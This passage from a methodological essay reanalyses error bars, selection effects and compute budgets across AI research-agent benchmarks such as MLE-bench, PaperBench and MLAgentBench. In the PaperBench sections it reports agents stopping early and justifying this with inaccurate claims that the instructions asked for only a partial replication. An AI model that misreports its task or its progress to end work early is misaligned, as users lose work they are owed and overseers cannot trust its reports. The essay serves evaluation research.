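Letting an oracle make only the final choice raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 9 to 13.) The oracle counts a run as winning a medal if any candidate in its tree would win one, so in roughly one run in ten, the agent had written a program that would win a medal but submitted one that wouldn't. This gap is larger than the 8.1-point improvement the paper reports for its best agent, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

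The final choice mattered more than the guidance during the search. Two of the agents, one using an evolutionary search and the other Monte Carlo tree search (which sometimes returns to less promising programs), gained nothing from also using the test score to guide the search. The other two always work on the current best program, as AIDE does. Their total gaps were 15 and 16.6 points, and the final choice accounted for more than 60% of each.

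This oracle's score is too high to be a realistic target. A test set is finite, so among hundreds of candidates some will do well on it by luck. The oracle benefits from that luck, so even a perfect judge of the programs' real quality would not close the whole gap.

Toledo and colleagues also tried submitting several candidates per run and counting the best. Submitting the top three by validation score added about 10% to performance. The best program was often near the top of the validation ranking, which shows that validation scores are informative. But this is still best-of-3 within a single run, because the hidden grader picks the winner. A user who can submit only one program doesn't get the benefit.

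Longer searches made the validation scores less trustworthy. The team calculated the medal rate, averaged over 20 runs, that AIDE would have had if its validation scores had been its test scores. This apparent medal rate kept rising for 24 hours, while the real one levelled off and then fell slightly. In a 90-hour experiment, the agent using Monte Carlo tree search began to get worse after about 50 hours. Another agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then declined.

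### Overfitting or noise

Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, and there is a good theoretical reason to expect it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains that an agent that repeatedly tests models on the same validation data, using each result to decide what to try next, can end up tuning its work to those examples. Its validation score then rises without any improvement on new data.

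Several of the same researchers later proposed a different explanation. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline on 30 MLE-bench competitions with agents that reported their own validation scores. They suspected that the scores were unreliable. Each program could split the data differently, so a mediocre program could win with a lucky split. In some runs, a bug in the evaluation code produced a perfect score, which no later candidate could beat.

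To test this, they had a separate program, rather than the agent, score every candidate on the same examples. They split the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice, and hid the labels for the last two parts from the agent. Performance stopped declining. The agent's average percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors it beat, was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours, compared with 56.8 and 56.3 with self-reported scores. Part of this improvement comes from a better search, since the reliable scores also guided which programs the agent worked on.

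A comparison between the two held-back parts of the data gives evidence against overfitting. Choosing the final program on the examples that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on examples the search had never used. If the agent had tuned its programs to the examples that guided the search, choosing on them should have worked badly. This fits the noise explanation, at least for searches of up to 72 hours, though the team warns that real overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

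Even with consistent scores, the chosen program was still about 4 percentile points behind the oracle's choice at 24 hours, and slightly less than that at 72 hours. This gap is not comparable with the medal-rate gap from the 2025 study, because a small change in rank may or may not change whether a program wins a medal.

The same paper tests best-of-k with selection by validation score. Eight agents, each with its own GPU, repeatedly wrote solutions from scratch with no memory of earlier ones, and the team took the solution that scored best on the final 10% of the data. The percentile rank rose by only about one point between 24 and 72 hours, from 64.0 to 65.2. The full system, whose agents could build on each other's programs, gained about four points over the same period. The formula predicts some slowdown, since m_k grows slowly at large k, but there may also be a limit to how well programs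 written from scratch can score, whatever the selection method.

### Current agents choosing for themselves

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, report both kinds of selection for much stronger agents. Their main results use the submission with the best validation score that the agent itself reported, and they give the oracle's choice for comparison. (On a second benchmark, NatureBench, they instead count a task as a success if the oracle's best run beats the published result.)

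With the GLM 5.2 model and 24 hours per task, the agent's self-selected submission trailed the oracle's by 6.8 percentile points when the agent started each solution from scratch, and by 1.9 points when it worked in one continuous session. The researchers suggest that an agent in a single session reuses the same validation code, so its scores stay comparable. They also say that part of the gap is unavoidable noise.

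They then ran three sessions in parallel on the same machine and took the submission with the best self-reported score from all three. In another variant, the agents could message each other. The table shows the results on 14 competitions.

| Setup | Percentile, self-selected | Percentile, oracle | Medal rate, self-selected | Medal rate, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 | 55.7% | 60.4% |
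| Three sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three sessions with messages | 58.9 | 68.6 | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Running three sessions instead of one raised the oracle's percentile by 2.5 points but the self-selected percentile by only 1.3, and the self-selected medal rate fell. These differences are well within the error margins, and the three sessions shared hardware, so they didn't have three times the resources. The drop with messages is too large to be due to chance. The agents in that setup still produced a medal-winning submission in 53.0% of runs, but in more than a third of those runs they chose a submission that didn't win a medal.

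## What the error bars cover

A score would change if the team reran the agent or chose different tasks. An error bar can cover the variation between runs, the variation between tasks, both, or a mixture that matches neither. Publications on these benchmarks differ in what they report, and a "±" does not always mean the same thing.

| Results | Meaning of the ± | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, main results | One standard error | 3, 16 or 36 |
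| PaperBench, main results | One standard error | 3 |
| MLAgentBench, success rates | No error given | 8 |
| AIDE, Weco's own Kaggle tests | No error given | – |
| AIDE, o1-preview with and without the scaffold | Not labelled | 3, judging by the scores |

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the average over unlimited repetitions. With plenty of data, the measured average plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

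### Seed error and task-sampling error

*Seed error* is the uncertainty from variation between the agent's runs on the same tasks. *Task-sampling error* is the uncertainty from testing on these tasks rather than others of the same kind. More runs reduce seed error, but only more tasks reduce task-sampling error.

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks, the agent makes n attempts at each, and its chance of success on task i is pᵢ. Then

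$$\text{seed error}^2 = \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nT} \qquad \text{task-sampling error}^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } p_i \text{ between tasks}}{T}$$

The two squares add up to the square of the combined error.

The table shows how big these errors could be under the earlier simple model of o1-preview, which has a 50% chance of a medal in 26 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions and no chance in the rest. This is only an illustration, because the real chances are unknown. All figures are in percentage points. The last column applies the formula that MLE-bench's printed errors fit, which the next part explains.

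| Runs per task | Seed error | Task-sampling error | Combined | MLE-bench's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 36 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

After 16 runs, the seed error is much smaller than the task-sampling error. Going from 16 runs to 36 would take another 36,000 GPU-hours and reduce the combined error from 2.9 points to 2.8.

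The seed error is enough to judge whether a rerun would reproduce 16.9%. Judging how good the agent is at Kaggle competitions in general also requires the error from the choice of competitions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives the rule that the unit of resampling should match the unit of variation, because repeated outputs on one task measure a different kind of variation than outputs on new tasks do.

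The task-sampling figure is rough because it assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool. Chan and colleagues chose their 75 competitions by hand. They also recommend the 22 easiest as a cheaper alternative to the full set, and o1-preview scores 34.3% on those, twice its overall score. The error bars don't cover differences that come from how the tasks were chosen. Having fewer tasks also makes the task-sampling error larger. If the agent's chances varied as much between RE-Bench's seven tasks as they do between the 75 in the model, the error would be more than three times as large.

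### How MLE-bench got its errors

The errors in MLE-bench's main results fit a textbook formula for a success rate p measured over N independent attempts:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

o1-preview made 16 attempts at each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, or 1,200 in total. With a medal rate of 16.9%, the binomial standard error is 1.1 points. GPT-4o made 2,700 attempts and had a medal rate of 8.7%, which gives 0.5 points. Both match the errors that MLE-bench reports.

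The printed error treats the 1,200 attempts as independent, each with the same chance of a medal. But they come from 75 competitions with very different chances, so the printed error is larger than the seed error and smaller than the combined error. With one run per task, an error calculated this way would equal the combined error. For o1-preview, the printed error implies a 95% interval of about 15% to 19%, while the combined error from the illustration implies about 11% to 23%.

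The formula also reveals a small inconsistency in the run counts. Chan and colleagues state that every agent had three runs except o1-preview and GPT-4o with AIDE. Three runs make 225 attempts, but Llama 3.1's submission rate of 46.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 225. All of Llama's rates and errors fit 300 attempts, or four runs, and those of the MLAB scaffold fit 375, or five. This hardly affects the results, but MLAB's 0.8% is probably three medals in 375 attempts.

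Wide error bars matter most when a team reports no difference. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU and concluded that performance was similar, at 10.2 ± 2.0% compared with 8.7 ± 0.5% on the standard machine. The difference has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the data would also fit a gain of five points, more than half of the original score. They have better evidence from several of the logs, where they found no attempt to use the second GPU.

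### An interval for pass@k

MLE-bench gives an error bar for its score at k = 1 but not for the 34.1% at k = 8. Neither the text on pass@k nor the plot's caption describes an interval for the rest of the curve.

A bootstrap would supply one. This method estimates the uncertainty in a result by redrawing the data many times:

1. Calculate pass@8 for each of the 75 competitions from its 16 runs.
2. Pick 75 competitions at random from the list, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
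3. Average their pass@8 values.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

This covers both kinds of error because each competition's value already reflects the random variation in its 16 runs. A comparison of two agents should use the same random list of competitions for both.

o1-preview's published pass@8 averages 0.341 across 75 competitions. Each competition's value lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error is at most about 5.5 percentage points. The illustrative model reaches this limit because its pass@8 is close to 1 in 26 competitions and 0 in the others. With that standard error, the 95% interval for o1-preview's pass@8 would run from about 23% to 45%.

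If the runs are redrawn within each competition, the spread of the redrawn values is a rough guide to the seed error alone, but their centre is not a good estimate of the score. Drawing 16 runs with replacement repeats some of them, which brings back the bias of the plug-in estimate. In the earlier example of 2 medals in 16 runs, the redrawn samples would average 0.66 instead of 0.77.

### What eight runs can show

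Huang and colleagues ran each MLAgentBench task eight times and printed success rates without errors. For a single task, eight runs leave a lot of room:

- An agent that never succeeds in eight runs could have a true success rate of up to 31%. At that rate, eight failures in a row still happen 5% of the time.
- An agent that succeeds twice could have a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%. This is the exact 95% interval, which leaves out rates that would produce a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5% of the time.
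- An agent that succeeds all eight times probably has a true rate of at least 69%.

The contrast that Huang and colleagues stress, between a 100% success rate on the house prices task and 0% on some recent Kaggle challenges, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be. They report success rates of 0–25% on the Kaggle challenges and on BabyLM, a language modelling task. If two of these tasks were equally hard and the agent succeeded in 2 of 16 runs, eight on each task, both successes would fall on the same task 47% of the time, giving success rates of 25% and 0%.

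The average over tasks is steadier across reruns. Claude 3 Opus succeeded in 39 of 104 runs (37.5%), and its results varied on only five of the 13 tasks, so the seed error is about 3 points at most. Its 11.5-point lead over GPT-4-turbo is roughly two and a half times the seed error of the difference, so it would probably still lead in a rerun. But success rates differ so much between tasks that the combined error on the 37.5% is at least 11 points. The benchmark therefore shows which model did better on these 13 tasks much more reliably than how often a model would succeed on similar ones.

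In Weco's tests, AIDE beat an average of 51.4% of human competitors across 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data. Jiang and colleagues give no error for this average, but their results for individual competitions range from 13% to 92%. That spread gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval of about 41% to 62%. A human working with ChatGPT averaged 41.2%, at the bottom of the interval. Comparing results within each competition would be more sensitive, but the paper gives only averages for AIDE's rivals.

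### PaperBench's errors

PaperBench is the easiest of these benchmarks to check because it reports the score of every run on every paper for most of the agents it tests. The table below recalculates the errors for the two strongest models. The basic scaffold let the model decide when it was finished, and the iterative scaffold did not. "Seed error" is calculated from the differences between the three runs' averages, and "combined error" from the differences between the 20 papers.

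| Model and scaffold | Average of each run (%) | Published score (%) | Seed error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 18.2, 21.7, 19.6 | 21.0 ± 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| o1, basic | 15.0, 11.5, 13.3 | 13.2 ± 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, iterative | 17.1, 16.9, 14.4 | 16.1 ± 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| o1, iterative | 26.3, 24.4, 22.5 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

All four printed errors are smaller than the recalculated seed errors, partly because of the formula. The usual estimate of a standard deviation from three runs divides the sum of squared deviations by two, one less than the number of runs, because the average comes from the same runs. The errors for individual papers in PaperBench's appendix fit a division by three, which makes them 18% smaller. Dividing by three explains the printed 0.8 for Claude with the basic scaffold. It would also give 0.8 for o1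 and 0.7 for Claude with the iterative scaffold, but the printed errors are 0.3 and 0.1. The source of those two printed errors is unclear.

Claude's headline score of 21.0% doesn't match the appendix either, where its 60 runs average 19.8%. The gap is larger than the reported error bar but doesn't change the ranking.

Three runs also give a poor estimate of how much runs vary, so a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of the usual two. For Claude with the basic scaffold, the seed error of 1.0 would mean an interval of about 4.4 points on either side.

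Scores on individual papers vary far more between runs than the average across papers. On one paper, o1 with the basic scaffold scored 45%, 23% and 10% in its three runs. On another, o3-mini with the iterative scaffold scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Starace and colleagues note the high variance and recommend several runs. Averaging over 20 papers cancels much of this variation, so three runs are more useful for the headline score than for the score on any one paper.

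The ranking of the two models on the basic scaffold is well supported. Claude leads o1 by 6.6 points in the appendix figures and scored higher on 15 of the 20 papers. The difference has a standard error of 2.6 points if the two averages are treated as independent. Comparing the models paper by paper removes the effect of some papers being hard for both, which reduces the standard error to 2.0 and makes the lead more than three standard errors.

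### Errors in the grading

A language model grades PaperBench submissions, which adds a source of error that the other benchmarks mostly avoid. The judge, o3-mini, agreed with human graders on 83% of requirements.

The judge's mistakes can be random or systematic. If a submission truly meets 20% of its 400 equally weighted requirements, and the judge gets 17% of its verdicts wrong on met and unmet requirements alike, the random error is only about 1.9 points for one paper and 0.4 points for an average over 20. The systematic error is much larger. The judge would wrongly fail 17% of the 80 met requirements and wrongly pass 17% of the 320 unmet ones, so the submission would score about 30% instead of 20%.

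GPT-4o averaged only 4.1% on PaperBench, and many of its submissions scored exactly zero. Those zeros would be nearly impossible if the judge passed 17% of unmet requirements in weak submissions, so its error rate must vary with the submission and may be higher when the code looks plausible. The test of the judge covered only five papers, too few to settle this.

The judge is also least reliable on code requirements, where the agents get nearly all their points. Its F1 score is 0.83 overall, 0.94 on whether results match, 0.82 on whether an experiment ran and 0.72 on whether the code looks correct. Claude with the basic scaffold met 35.4% of the code requirements, 1.8% of the execution requirements and 0.7% of the results requirements.

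PaperBench's error bars include the judge's random error, because the judge grades each of the three runs separately and any inconsistency adds to the differences between them. They do not include the judge's systematic bias, which only more human grading would reveal, however many runs were added. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that scoring one fixed run repeatedly measures the evaluator's variability, which is separate from the agent's. Grading the same PaperBench submissions several times would show how much of the seed error comes from the judge.

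### A significance claim for AIDE

Jiang and colleagues make the most specific statistical claim in this group of papers. They compare o1-preview with and without AIDE on MLE-bench's 22 easiest competitions and report significant improvements, with "p < 0.01 for all metrics, two-tailed t-test". A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if AIDE had no effect. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the test was paired or whether it compared runs, competitions or single attempts.

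All the rates are multiples of 1/66, which fits three runs on 22 competitions. The ± figures are standard deviations of the three runs' rates, not standard errors. Without AIDE, o1-preview won four golds in 66 attempts (6.1 ± 2.6%). If the runs won one, one and two golds, the standard deviation is 2.6 points, and no split of the four golds gives a standard error of 2.6. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ± in results copied from MLE-bench means one standard error.

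With this reading, a standard unpaired t-test on the three run rates per setup gives the p-values in the last column.

| Metric | Without AIDE (%) | With AIDE (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid submission | 63.6 ± 4.5 | 92.4 ± 2.6 | 0.0007 |
| Above the median human | 13.6 | 59.1 ± 4.5 | below 0.001 |
| Any medal | 7.6 ± 2.6 | 36.4 ± 7.9 | 0.004 |
| Gold medal | 6.1 ± 2.6 | 21.2 ± 6.9 | 0.024 |

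The claim holds for three of the four metrics, but not for gold medals. Other unpaired tests don't support it for gold either. Treating the 66 attempts in each setup as independent gives a p-value of about 0.011, and a t-test that allows unequal variances gives about 0.05. If the ± figures were standard errors, the lowest possible p-value would be about 0.04.

A paired test, which compares the two setups competition by competition, could still give a p-value below 0.01, depending on how the ten extra golds are spread. If AIDE won one extra gold in each of ten competitions and lost none, p would be about 0.0004. If nearly all the extra golds came from three competitions where AIDE won gold every time and plain o1-preview never did, p would be about 0.06. The paper doesn't give results for each competition, so readers can't confirm or rule out the claim about gold medals.

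None of this casts much doubt on AIDE's usefulness. The improvement in medals is large on any reasonable test, and the 36.4% from three runs is close to the 34.3% that Chan and colleagues found on the same competitions with 16 runs. The size of the improvement is less certain. Jiang and colleagues call it "nearly fivefold", but the lower rate comes from only five medals. Even if all 66 attempts in each setup were independent, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about two to twelve.

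### How many runs a comparison needs

Work from 2026 on agent evaluation mostly starts from the other end, with the number of runs a team needs to detect a given improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues assume that an agent's total score varies between runs according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The usual formula for the number of runs per agent is then

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

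where Δ is the true gap between the two agents. The 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. On SWE-bench Verified, σ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across their experiments, with a median of 1.5. The 36 runs mentioned earlier for a one-point gap assume the median, and the steadiest agent would need only 8. Gaps of 10 points may need only one run.

These numbers don't apply to research benchmarks, which have far fewer tasks and so a larger σ. In the illustrative model of MLE-bench, one pass over the 75 competitions has a seed error of 3.4 points. Detecting a two-point gain would take 46 passes per agent, or about 83,000 GPU-hours each, while a five-point gain would take eight passes. On PaperBench, the run averages in the table above have standard deviations of 1.5 to 1.9 points, so at best three runs per agent can reliably detect gaps of about four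 points. All these figures cover only seed error, so they don't show whether a gap would hold on other tasks.

The estimates are higher still for agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines these methods, in which each run produces a different scaffold that may be better or worse than the last. The median improvement claimed in nine papers on the subject was 3.4 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of the claims, would take 181 runs on Terminal-Bench. Many of the score distributions also have several peaks, because some runs end with a good scaffold and others with a poor one, so a mean and standard error from three runs describe them badly.

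Reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, had the same problem earlier. *Identical Runs, Different Results* recounts how researchers in that field found that comparisons based on a few runs were unreliable, and how interval estimates became the recommended practice by 2021. Unlike a broad benchmark, the paper uses a single task, with 52 runs of each pairing it tests. This design measures seed error precisely but cannot measure task-sampling error.

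Agent benchmarks have been slower to change. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* compares two recent benchmarks for agents that build games and finds confidence intervals for each agent in GameDevBench but not in GameCraft-Bench. It also warns that an interval can't make two different success measures comparable, and recommends reporting a typical attempt separately from the best attempt within a budget. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about choosing the best run after looking at the results. An ordinary standard error describes a typical run, so attaching it to the best of several runs makes a selected score look like a measured average.

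## Whether the compared runs had the same budget

Eight attempts can use eight times as much compute as one, so a best-of-k score is hard to interpret without the total budget. Chan and colleagues capped each MLE-bench attempt at 24 hours, so o1-preview's 16.9% with one attempt took up to 24 hours per competition, and its 34.1% with eight attempts took up to 192. Over all 75 competitions, eight attempts take up to 14,400 GPU-hours. At the paper's reported average usage, the model would also process about a billion input tokens (words or pieces of words) and generate 120 million.

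Such results can be compared by their *score at budget*, the score an agent reaches with a stated total of hours, tokens or money, however the user splits that total into attempts. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives a budget of 8 hours per task for RE-Bench and compares the model with human experts who had the same time. Most best-of-k scores come with only a cap per attempt, so readers have to multiply that cap by k to get the total budget.

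Attempts can also run in parallel. Someone with eight machines gets eight results within a day, the same wait as for one attempt, but pays eight times as much.

### One long run or several short ones

MLE-bench has enough data to compare the two ways of using a larger budget. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o with AIDE for 24 hours per competition and, in a separate experiment, for 100 hours.

| GPT-4o with AIDE | Maximum hours per competition | Medal rate | Who chooses the submission |
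|---|---|---|---|
| One 24-hour run | 24 | 8.7% | AIDE |
| One 100-hour run | 100 | 11.8% | AIDE |
| Best of four 24-hour runs | 96 | 13.7% to 17.0% | AIDE within each run, the hidden grader between runs |
| Best of six 24-hour runs | 144 | 17.0% | AIDE within each run, the hidden grader between runs |

The best of four is the closest match to 100 hours, but the MLE-bench paper plots that score without giving its value. The range in the table comes from the shape of the curve. Each extra attempt adds less to pass@k than the one before, so pass@4 must lie above 13.7%, the value at k = 4 on a straight line from 8.7% at k = 1 to 17.0% at k = 6. The simple model from earlier, in which GPT-4o has a 50% chance of a medal in 13 competitions and no chance in the rest, gives about 16%.

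For roughly the same number of hours, four short runs beat one long run by at least two points. Extra runs also seem to use fewer GPU-hours per additional medal than a longer run does. Extending the run from 24 to 100 hours won medals in about 2.3 more competitions, at about 2,450 GPU-hours each. Going from one run to six won medals in about 6.2 more, at about 1,450 GPU-hours each.

However, the hidden grader chose among the short runs, while AIDE had to choose its own answer at the end of the long one. A user who did four short runs and picked one at random would average 8.7%, below the long run's 11.8%. To match the long run, the user's way of choosing would have to capture somewhere between 40% and 60% of the gain that the hidden grader gets from four runs. MLE-bench's experiments don't show whether validation scores are good enough for that.

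There are two other reasons to be careful with the 11.8%. First, the limit on candidate programs rose along with the time limit. The 24-hour runs stopped at 500 candidates, or about one every three minutes, and an agent could reach that limit early in a competition with a small dataset. Chan and colleagues raised it to 5,000 for the 100-hour runs, so some of the gain may come from extra candidates that would have fitted into 24 hours. Second, they report the 11.8% without an error. Their default was three runs per competition, but 11.8% is not a whole number of medals out of 225 attempts, and the smallest number of complete runs that fits is six. With three to six runs, the error by MLE-bench's own formula would be 1.5 to 2.2 points, and the gain over 24 hours is only 3.1 points.

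GPT-4o won most of its medals early, with a significant number in the first couple of hours and slow gains after that. This suggests that 24-hour attempts were longer than necessary in many competitions, and that more, shorter attempts might have done better on the same budget. Competitions with a lot of data would be the exceptions. AIDE let a single program run for up to nine hours, so a 24-hour attempt has room for only two programs that run that long.

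### Time caps and time spent

Agents often use much less than their budget cap allows. Chan and colleagues gave all three scaffolds they compared the same 24 hours, but MLAB and OpenHands often quit early, so their medal rates and AIDE's come from runs of very different lengths.

To keep agents from stopping early, the team told every agent how much time it had, added the remaining time and steps to its prompts, and rewrote the description of MLAB's "Final Answer" tool to say that the agent should use it only after exhausting every way to improve. Agents still stopped early. Other runs ended because the agent started programs that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process.

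The agents' limits also differed somewhat. OpenHands could take at most 500 steps, compared with 2,000 for MLAB, and OpenHands' containers could use only 100 GiB of the machine's 440 GB of memory.

An agent that stops after ten minutes could restart 143 times within its 24-hour limit. Comparing it with AIDE on an equal time budget would mean allowing those restarts and then choosing among the results. Nobody ran that comparison on MLE-bench. MLAB won so few medals that restarts probably wouldn't have made it competitive, but OpenHands, which won medals at about half AIDE's rate, might have come much closer to AIDE.

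Hardware allowances can go unused in the same way. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1 ± 1.0% of attempts on a machine with no GPU, compared with 8.7 ± 0.5% on the standard machine. The 1,800 GPU-hours in a pass through MLE-bench are hours of access to a GPU, which seems to have made little difference to the score, at least for this agent.

PaperBench had the same problem. Starace and colleagues gave agents 12 hours per paper, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that the replication was complete or that they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. After the attempt, the script that reproduces the results could run for another 12 hours on a fresh machine, but the average script took 5.5 minutes.

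The 12-hour limit didn't include time an agent spent retrying model calls after rate limits or server errors, so a run could take longer than 12 hours. This seems fair, since the agent didn't cause the delays, but a user would still have to wait through them.

### Forcing agents to use their time

Starace and colleagues renamed the "submit" tool in BasicAgent, their main scaffold, to "end task" to discourage models from using it too soon, but this had limited success. Most models that quit early justified it by claiming that the instructions asked for only a partial replication.

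IterativeAgent removes the tool and prompts the model at every turn to take only the next step towards replicating the paper. Starace and colleagues tested three models with both scaffolds.

| Model | BasicAgent, 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 12 hours | IterativeAgent, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | – |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | – |

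o3-mini's score more than tripled and o1's nearly doubled under the same cap. It is tempting to read this as the value of the unused hours, but the new scaffold changed the prompts as well as the stopping rule, and the experiment can't separate the two. Claude's result suggests that the prompts matter. Claude rarely quit early with BasicAgent, so it had little to gain from losing the option, and its score fell by about five points. The team suspects that a version of BasicAgent without the option to stop, and with the prompts otherwise unchanged, could put Claude back ahead of o1.

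Extra time alone helped o1 much less. With the same scaffold, tripling the cap from 12 hours to 36 raised its score by 1.6 points. The published standard errors are 0.7 points for the shorter runs and 0.3 for the longer ones, so the gain is about two standard errors of the difference, which is weak evidence when each figure comes from only three runs. Three separate 12-hour runs also take 36 hours, and the best of the three on each paper would probably average more than the 36-hour score of 26.0%, because o1's scores on single papers vary a lot between runs. As on MLE-bench, though, picking the best run would require the hidden grader.

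Current models differ in how well they keep to a time they are given. *AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to spend a set number of minutes on a task and measured how long they took. On one task, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding agent Codex took 5.2 minutes when asked for 5 and 20.6 when asked for 20. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code took 13.4 and 15.6 minutes, so its running time hardly depended on the request. In Codex, it took 51.2 and 66.8 minutes. These tasks last minutes rather than a day, and a requested time is not quite the same as a cap. But the results show that a stated time limit is still a poor guide to how long some agents run, and that the scaffold can change the running time several-fold.

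### Unequal limits on MLAgentBench

In MLAgentBench, Huang and colleagues limited both the number of actions and the time in each attempt. They set the limit at 50 actions but lowered it to 30 for GPT-4 because its API calls were expensive. This may have brought GPT-4's spending closer to the other models', but it made their action limits less equal.

Two agents with 50 actions each can also use very different amounts of computing time and text. Listing the files in a folder counts as one action, and so does running a training script. Some actions, such as editing a script from a written instruction, make a separate call to a language model.

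The runs compared in MLAgentBench had the same budget cap but used different amounts of it. GPT-4-turbo used 51% fewer tokens than the average agent, largely because it finished and submitted early. Claude 3 Opus used nearly the most tokens and the most time, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a slower API and longer experiments. Opus had a 37.5% success rate and GPT-4-turbo had 26.0%, but Opus used at least twice as many tokens per attempt.

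A fairer comparison would give GPT-4-turbo two attempts for each one by Opus. Its pass@2, calculated from the published success rates, is 37.9%, almost the same as Opus's single-attempt score. Some of GPT-4-turbo's score is luck on the condensation trail task, which the unchanged starter code passes 40% of the time. Without that task, GPT-4-turbo gets 33.6% with two attempts and Opus gets 40.6% with one. Opus's lead on the remaining 12 tasks is therefore 7 points, compared with nearly 18 when each model gets one attempt. The two-attempt score again relies on someone knowing which attempt succeeded, and the two models' tokens had different prices.

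### What a success costs

Eight passes over MLAgentBench with GPT-4-turbo cost about $480 and produced 27 successes, an average of about $18 per success. Huang and colleagues give the cost of a success as $231, about 13 times as much. All 27 successes were on seven of the tasks. If every run cost the same, about $4.60, then the 48 runs on the other six tasks cost about $220 and produced no successes, while each success on the seven tasks cost about $10.

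| Task | Successes in 8 runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 7 | $5 |
| Paper categories, condensation trails | 5 each | $7 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 4 | $9 |
| Feedback | 3 | $12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | $18 |
| Film reviews | 1 | $37 |
| The other six | 0 | No estimate |

Dividing the cost of a run by the success rate gives the expected cost of retrying until a run succeeds. For the last row, that cost is infinite. A user doesn't know in advance which row a new problem belongs to, so a sensible retry policy needs a limit, and the money spent on hopeless tasks before giving up is part of the cost of the successes. The $18 average includes that money only because Huang and colleagues stopped at eight runs. With 16 runs per task, the average would stay about the same, since every task would get twice as many runs. But an agent that stopped as soon as it succeeded would spend most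 of its later attempts on the tasks it can't do.

Retrying also requires recognising a success, and MLAgentBench's evaluator uses test data that the agent doesn't have.

### Why teams run so few attempts

MLE-bench's rule is to report pass@k only for k up to half the number of runs, so estimating pass@8 under that rule takes 16 complete passes through a benchmark. The table shows what 16 passes would cost, based on each team's own estimate for one pass. The MLE-bench row leaves out the cost of the language model, and the PaperBench row includes grading, at $66 per paper.

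| Benchmark | One pass | Passes behind the main scores | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAgentBench, GPT-4-turbo | $60 | 8 ($480) | $960 |
| MLE-bench, o1-preview | 1,800 GPU-hours | 16 (28,800 GPU-hours) | 28,800 GPU-hours |
| PaperBench, o1 with IterativeAgent | $9,320 | 3 ($27,960) | $149,120 |

A best-of-8 score on PaperBench would therefore have cost about $150,000 for one model and one scaffold. API rate limits can also restrict runs, and Anthropic's kept Starace and colleagues from finishing their tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

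PaperBench also offers a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. It needs no GPU, and grading falls to about $10 per paper. The paper estimates that attempts would need only half the time, at about $4,000 per pass, and suggests shortening them further because o1's scores mostly levelled off after the first hour. Code-Dev is less accurate, however. o1 scored 43.4% on it, and its results there correlate only weakly with its results on the full benchmark (r = 0.48).

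Later researchers took up the suggestion. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests whether agents replicate papers better when they can consult a library that links research ideas to working code. The team ran BasicAgent and IterativeAgent for one hour per attempt on a five-paper subset of Code-Dev, which they chose because they lacked funding, and reported the best of three attempts throughout. They say they used the best of three to reduce the effect of random variation and tool failures. It does protect against a crashed attempt, but like any best-of-k score, it would also favour a method that only made the agent's results more variable.

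The agent had three hours per paper in total, with or without the library. With o3-mini, the library raised IterativeAgent's average from 24.6% to 31.9%. However, that limit covers only the agent's own run. Beforehand, another model had picked out the key techniques of each target paper, and an automated pipeline had built the library by collecting related papers with public code, rewriting the code and debugging it until it ran. Someone replicating a single paper would have to do all of this work for that paper, rather than spreading it across hundreds of papers in the same field.

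The one-hour limit also applied to only two of the three agents in the study. The third, PaperCoder, follows a fixed workflow and scored 42.3% with o3-mini and no library, against 24.6% for IterativeAgent. That lead may come from a better design, more time, or both.

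## How agents were compared with human experts

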